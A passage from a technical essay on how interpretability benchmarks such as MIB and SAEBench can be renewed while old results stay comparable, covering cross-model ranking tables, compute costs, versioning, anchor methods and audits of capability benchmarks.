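A practical task can also become too easy, or irrelevant. Detecting harmful requests in DeepMind's data was already too easy for a linear probe when the team published its results. The AIMO challenge could become uninformative if future models cope with rewording and typing errors, because nearly every label would then be 1 and a program that always answers "robust" would score close to 100%.

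Google DeepMind expects to replace proxy tasks and advises researchers to do so whenever a task stops tracking the goal behind it. The comparison that Kantamneni and colleagues designed could still be used with new tasks, because it isn't specific to SAEs, Gemma or even language models. It tests whether adding a method to the best available alternatives improves results on new data, with the method chosen before anyone sees the test scores. But it gives researchers no basis for choosing the tasks. Someone who wants an inexpensive filter for harmful requests and someone who wants proof that a model is honest could both follow the procedure exactly and reach opposite conclusions about the same method.

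## How can a benchmark be renewed and its old results still count?

Google DeepMind's researchers can drop a proxy task once it stops being useful. Benchmark maintainers have less freedom, because changing the test can make old scores impossible to compare with new ones. But they can't leave an interpretability benchmark unchanged for long either. A new AI model can take the same MNIST test as older ones, but MIB tests interpretability methods on specific AI models, so each new generation of models makes it less relevant.

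### Do rankings hold on other models?

GPT-2 Small, the oldest model in MIB, dates from 2019, and the other three ordinary models date from 2024. SAEBench's own SAEs cover only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, from 2024, and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, from 2023. Newer models are often far larger. Many also write long chains of reasoning before answering, whereas the answers in MIB's tasks are a word, a number or a letter.

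GPT-2 is still a convenient subject because it takes little compute to run, researchers have studied its IOI circuit in detail, and more methods have been scored on it than on the larger models. But those scores are of limited use if the methods rank differently on other models.

The results that Arad and colleagues list allow a rough check. These are the CPR scores for IOI, where higher is better, for six of MIB's baselines:

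| Method | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) | Gemma-2 (2 billion) | Llama-3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, integrated gradients over inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
| Edges, integrated gradients over activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Edges, plain attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| Edges, plain, with average values | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
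| Nodes, integrated gradients | 0.76 | 0.29 | 1.52 | 0.42 |
| Nodes, plain attribution patching | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Integrated gradients over the inputs ranks first or ties for first on all four models, so someone who had tested only GPT-2 would have picked a good method for Llama-3.1. The rest of the ranking varies more. Plain attribution patching on edges, for example, is third on GPT-2, last on Qwen-2.5 and fourth on the other two. On MCQA, even the best of these six methods differs from model to model.

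In the other track, DAS has the highest average of the baselines for both MCQA variables in all three models tested. That is encouraging, but the models differ in developer and training data as well as size, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. They also provide no evidence about models much larger than Llama-3.1.

The evidence on SAEs suggests the opposite. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues add that its advantages were clearest for the largest dictionaries and might shrink or disappear for smaller ones. A developer who tested the design only at a small scale could have abandoned it.

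### The cost of larger models

The obvious remedy is to add larger models, but the computation some methods need grows much faster than the size of the model. Exact edge patching runs the model once per edge for every example. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which makes about 32,000 edges if we count the three inputs of each head separately. Llama-3.1 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes about 1.6 million. Llama-3.1 therefore needs about 50 times as many runs, and each run takes roughly 70 times as much computation because the model has about 70 times as many parameters, so the total computation is more than 3,000 times as high.

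Exact patching patches edges one by one, and attribution patching avoids most of that computation. Optimal ablation and mask learning don't patch edges one by one, but their training takes many passes through the model. Exact patching, optimal ablation and mask learning all proved impractical on MIB's larger models. Exact patching and optimal ablation have scores on only three of the eleven model-task pairs, all with GPT-2 or Qwen-2.5.

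The results for new methods have similar gaps. Arad and colleagues list CPR scores for five of the shared task's circuit methods, but they give only 21 of the 55 scores possible across the eleven pairs. All five methods have scores on the three pairs that the organisers required, while each of the other eight pairs has a score for at most one new method.

These gaps can mislead people because they don't occur at random. For IOI in GPT-2, exact patching had the best CPR of MIB's baselines, at 2.30 against 1.85 for integrated gradients over the inputs. Nobody knows whether it would also win on Llama-3.1. A benchmark that replaced its small models with large ones would mostly compare methods that need little compute, and the winner might rank first only because more demanding methods were missing. Arad and colleagues didn't measure running time, but they suggest that comparing methods' compute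 requirements would help researchers choose between them. Organisers could also give each method the same amount of compute, so that exact patching could be included using fewer examples.

SAEBench has a different problem, which is the time its evaluations take. *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the software's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives timings for a consumer graphics card. Evaluating one moderately sized SAE on Gemma-2-2B takes about 115 minutes, after some three hours of preparation that later evaluations can reuse. For each design, SAEBench trained 18 SAEs, covering three dictionary sizes and six levels of sparsity. Evaluating all 18 at this rate would take about 35 hours, not counting any repeats to measure noise.

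Changing the subject model takes only a few small edits to the software, but someone has to train SAEs for the new model. A full set, with seven designs at 18 settings each, is 126 SAEs. The baseline SAEs for the current models were each trained on 500 million tokens, and training SAEs for a larger model on the same amount of text would take far more compute.

### Rescoring and rerunning

Some renewals take much less work than this. MIB's entrants upload their circuits or featurizers, and SAEBench's SAEs are public, so maintainers who change only the scoring can rescore old entries without help from the original teams. They can't reuse those entries if they change the subject model, because a circuit in GPT-2 isn't a circuit in any other model.

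| Change | What old results need |
|---|---|
| A new scoring formula, or a correction to a faulty test pair | Rescoring of the stored circuits, featurizers or SAEs |
| New test sentences for the same task and model | Rescoring on the new sentences |
| A new kind of counterfactual or ablation | Rescoring, and probably a rerun, since the method prepared for the old kind |
| A new subject model | A rerun of every method |
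| A new language model as judge | Ratings of the same outputs by both judges |

The format of an entry affects how easily it can be reused. MIB accepts either an importance score for every edge or a list of the edges included at each of nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50%. If the maintainers wanted to give small circuits more weight and added a size of 0.05%, they could use the importance scores to build a circuit of that size, but they could not tell from the lists which edges to drop from the smallest circuit. The same would be true if they counted nodes instead of edges. Requiring importance scores wherever a method produces them would make old entries easier to reuse in later versions, although some methods choose a whole circuit at once and produce no such scores.

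### Version numbers and their limits

Karvonen and colleagues released a beta version of SAEBench in December 2024 and version 1.0 in March 2025. They kept the original post online below a list of changes, and the results browser shows the old and new scores as separate releases. This prevents readers from comparing old and new scores as if they came from the same test.

But a version number doesn't show why a score changed. Between the two releases, the team altered the training of ReLU SAEs, standardised training settings across designs, replaced Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, and added Matryoshka SAEs and the RAVEL metric. When ReLU SAEs went from low absorption to the highest of any design, the team found a likely cause only after inspecting them. Changing one thing at a time or scoring the old SAEs with the new code would make such reversals easier to explain.

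Published code lets researchers renew a benchmark and keep using its old results, provided the code still runs. SAEBench's maintainers update its main code as the libraries it depends on change, so they also keep a separate copy with every dependency fixed at the version used for the paper. They promise on the PyPI page that this copy "will not change over time". Results can still vary slightly with the batch size (the number of texts processed together), which people often adjust to fit their graphics card.

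The judge is a more serious weakness. SAEBench's automated interpretability metric relies on GPT-4o mini, which the frozen copy can't include because OpenAI runs the model on its own servers. If OpenAI withdrew it, nobody could score a new SAE on quite the same terms as the old ones. Maintainers can prepare by having a second judge rate the same latents while the first is still available. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show whether the new judge gives lower scores overall and whether it ranks the SAEs differently. An open-weight judge would avoid the problem, since anyone could keep a copy.

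Private test sets similarly make a benchmark depend on the people who run it. If MIB's organisers stopped scoring entries, new methods could no longer get scores on the private sentences. When the organisers retire a version, they could publish its private set so that anyone can use the old version for comparison.

### When to retire a metric or a task

Chanin's audit concluded that TPP and SCR should not be used to evaluate SAEs. SAEBench 0.6.0, the version on PyPI in May 2026, still includes both metrics, and its documentation has no rule for retiring one. Removing them would shrink Matryoshka's lead in the earlier results, even though the SAEs themselves would be the same.

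The software now includes the newer sae-probes version of sparse probing alongside the original, so researchers can run both on the same SAEs and see how the scores relate before they stop using the older test.

A benchmark's maintainers could agree in advance to retire a score from the ranking once the leading methods differ by less than repeated runs do. They should apply this rule to each score separately. For IOI in Llama-3.1, plain attribution patching and both versions with integrated gradients have a CMD of 0.01, so CMD cannot rank them, but their CPR scores still range from 0.85 to 2.08. MIB could drop this CMD score from its averages and keep the CPR score. The CMD score would remain useful for checking software, since a correct installation should still give about 0.01.

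### Linking two versions with anchor methods

When a change requires reruns, maintainers can save money by rerunning only a few methods, called anchor methods, on both versions. Exam boards similarly repeat some questions from last year's paper to find out whether this year's is harder.

Suppose a benchmark's second version has new models and tasks, and researchers run methods A and B on both versions. Method C appears later, and its developers run it only on the second version. Higher scores are better.

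| Method | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| C | Not tested | 0.55 |

On version 2, the only version on which both methods were tested, C scored 0.55 and B scored 0.50. If repeated runs show that this lead is larger than the noise, we can conclude that C is better than B on that version. A leaderboard that mixed the versions could still rank B above C, because B scored 0.70 on version 1. We can also conclude that version 2 is harder for A and B, since neither method changed and both scored 0.20 lower on it.

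Two anchors can't establish what C would have scored on version 1. Adding 0.20 to its score gives 0.75, but this assumes that the new version lowers every method's score by the same amount. The assumption that C would have kept 5/7 of its score, as B did, fits almost as well and gives 0.55 × 7/5 = 0.77. Neither estimate allows for the possibility that C suits the new models better than the old ones, in which case it might score only 0.65 on version 1, below B. The table of IOI scores shows a similar reversal, with plain attribution patching beating the variant that uses average values by 1.20 to 0.29 on GPT-2 but losing to it by 0.26 to 0.71 on Qwen-2.5.

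Running C on version 1 with the original models, data and scoring code would show whether the constant shift predicts its score correctly. If C scores 0.75, it does. If C scores 0.65, B is better on the old test and C is better on the new one, so the choice between them depends on which test is more like the user's own problem. If version 1 no longer runs, C's score on it remains unknown.

Anchors work best when they include different kinds of method and their scores are spread out. MIB's random circuits make a steady lower anchor, with a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 on all eleven pairs, but they don't show how hard a task is for a good method.

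Rerunning an anchor can also reveal errors. If a baseline's score on an unchanged test differs from its published score, as happened to one team in the 2025 shared task, something in the set-up is different. A new method's score from that set-up isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard either. For this reason, the SAEBench software comes with baseline SAEs and their results, and its documentation advises developers to train comparable baselines at several levels of sparsity alongside any new design.

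### MIB and SAEBench in late 2026

Mueller and colleagues call MIB a "stable standard" on its project page and a living benchmark in their paper. Researchers have used it since its publication, but there is little evidence that it has been renewed. The last organised round of entries, a shared task whose findings appeared in November 2025, used the same four ordinary models as the original paper. Arad and colleagues wrote that the leaderboard would stay open in both tracks. The 2026 study of the RelP attribution method then used MIB's Llama-3.1 tasks, so researchers outside the shared task have adopted the test.

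By mid-August 2025, five contributors had made 108 changes to the leaderboard's files on Hugging Face, the site that hosts it. The changes included a repair to the handling of ARC entries and a correction to inconsistent variable names for IOI and RAVEL. They came within months of MIB's release, so they don't show how well anyone has maintained it in 2026.

The BlackboxNLP workshop ran the 2025 shared task, but its *Call for Papers* for the October 2026 meeting in Budapest doesn't mention MIB. It instead announces a special track for papers that reproduce established interpretability results and test them more rigorously. The organisers, who include Arad, Mueller and Belinkov from the MIB team, encourage random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on other datasets and models. Researchers can apply these to any method, and the track might show how far familiar findings extend beyond models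 like GPT-2. The track won't fill the gaps in MIB's tables unless someone chooses to reproduce those results.

SAEBench shows clearer signs of renewal. Its developers invited others to contribute evaluations in 2024, and the software has since added RAVEL and sae-probes. It accepts any SAE that can encode and decode activations, so it can test new SAE designs without a new version of the benchmark. But in May 2026 its baseline SAEs still covered one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, as they had in early 2025. Maintainers have found it easier to add metrics than models, as expected given the costs.

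### Lessons from tests of AI capability

AI capability benchmarks have been renewed more often. SWE-bench Verified gives models real software bugs to fix and runs a set of tests on each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it no longer considered the benchmark a useful measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training.

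Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The ARC Prize Foundation instead gives each new kind of puzzle in ARC-AGI, its series of reasoning puzzles, a new number, so a score on ARC-AGI-3 can't be mistaken for one on ARC-AGI-1.

Interpretability benchmarks can copy the version numbering and the audits. An audit should sensibly begin with the items that every method fails, since a faulty item will often be among them. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a version number may not be enough to make results comparable. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its standard software for connecting a model to the test, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Published results therefore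 have to specify the connecting software, just as the results of a circuit test have to specify the type of ablation.

Contamination causes a different problem in interpretability benchmarks. MIB scores interpretability methods, not the subject model, so the concern isn't that memorising an ARC science question inflates the model's score. But the model may recall the answer instead of working it out, and a circuit for recall may differ from one for reasoning. New test questions would therefore help to keep the behaviour under study the same.

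Correcting the answer key is much harder for an interpretability benchmark than for one in programming or mathematics. A programmer can show that a rejected repair works, and a mathematician can show that the official solution to a problem is wrong. Epoch AI could then re-mark an old answer with the corrected key. If MIB's test rejects a featurizer for the carry variable, nobody can check that result by looking up how Llama-3.1 adds. ARC-AGI-3 can use people as a reference point because they can solve all its environments, but no person can supply the correct explanation of a language model for comparison.

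MIB's maintainers can correct ordinary mistakes, such as a sentence paired with the wrong counterfactual answer, but they don't know what should replace the carrying hypothesis. They could add a second causal model, based on the heuristics that language models may use for arithmetic, and report scores for both. A featurizer's old result would then remain valid as a result about carrying, even if researchers later decided that Llama-3.1 doesn't carry.
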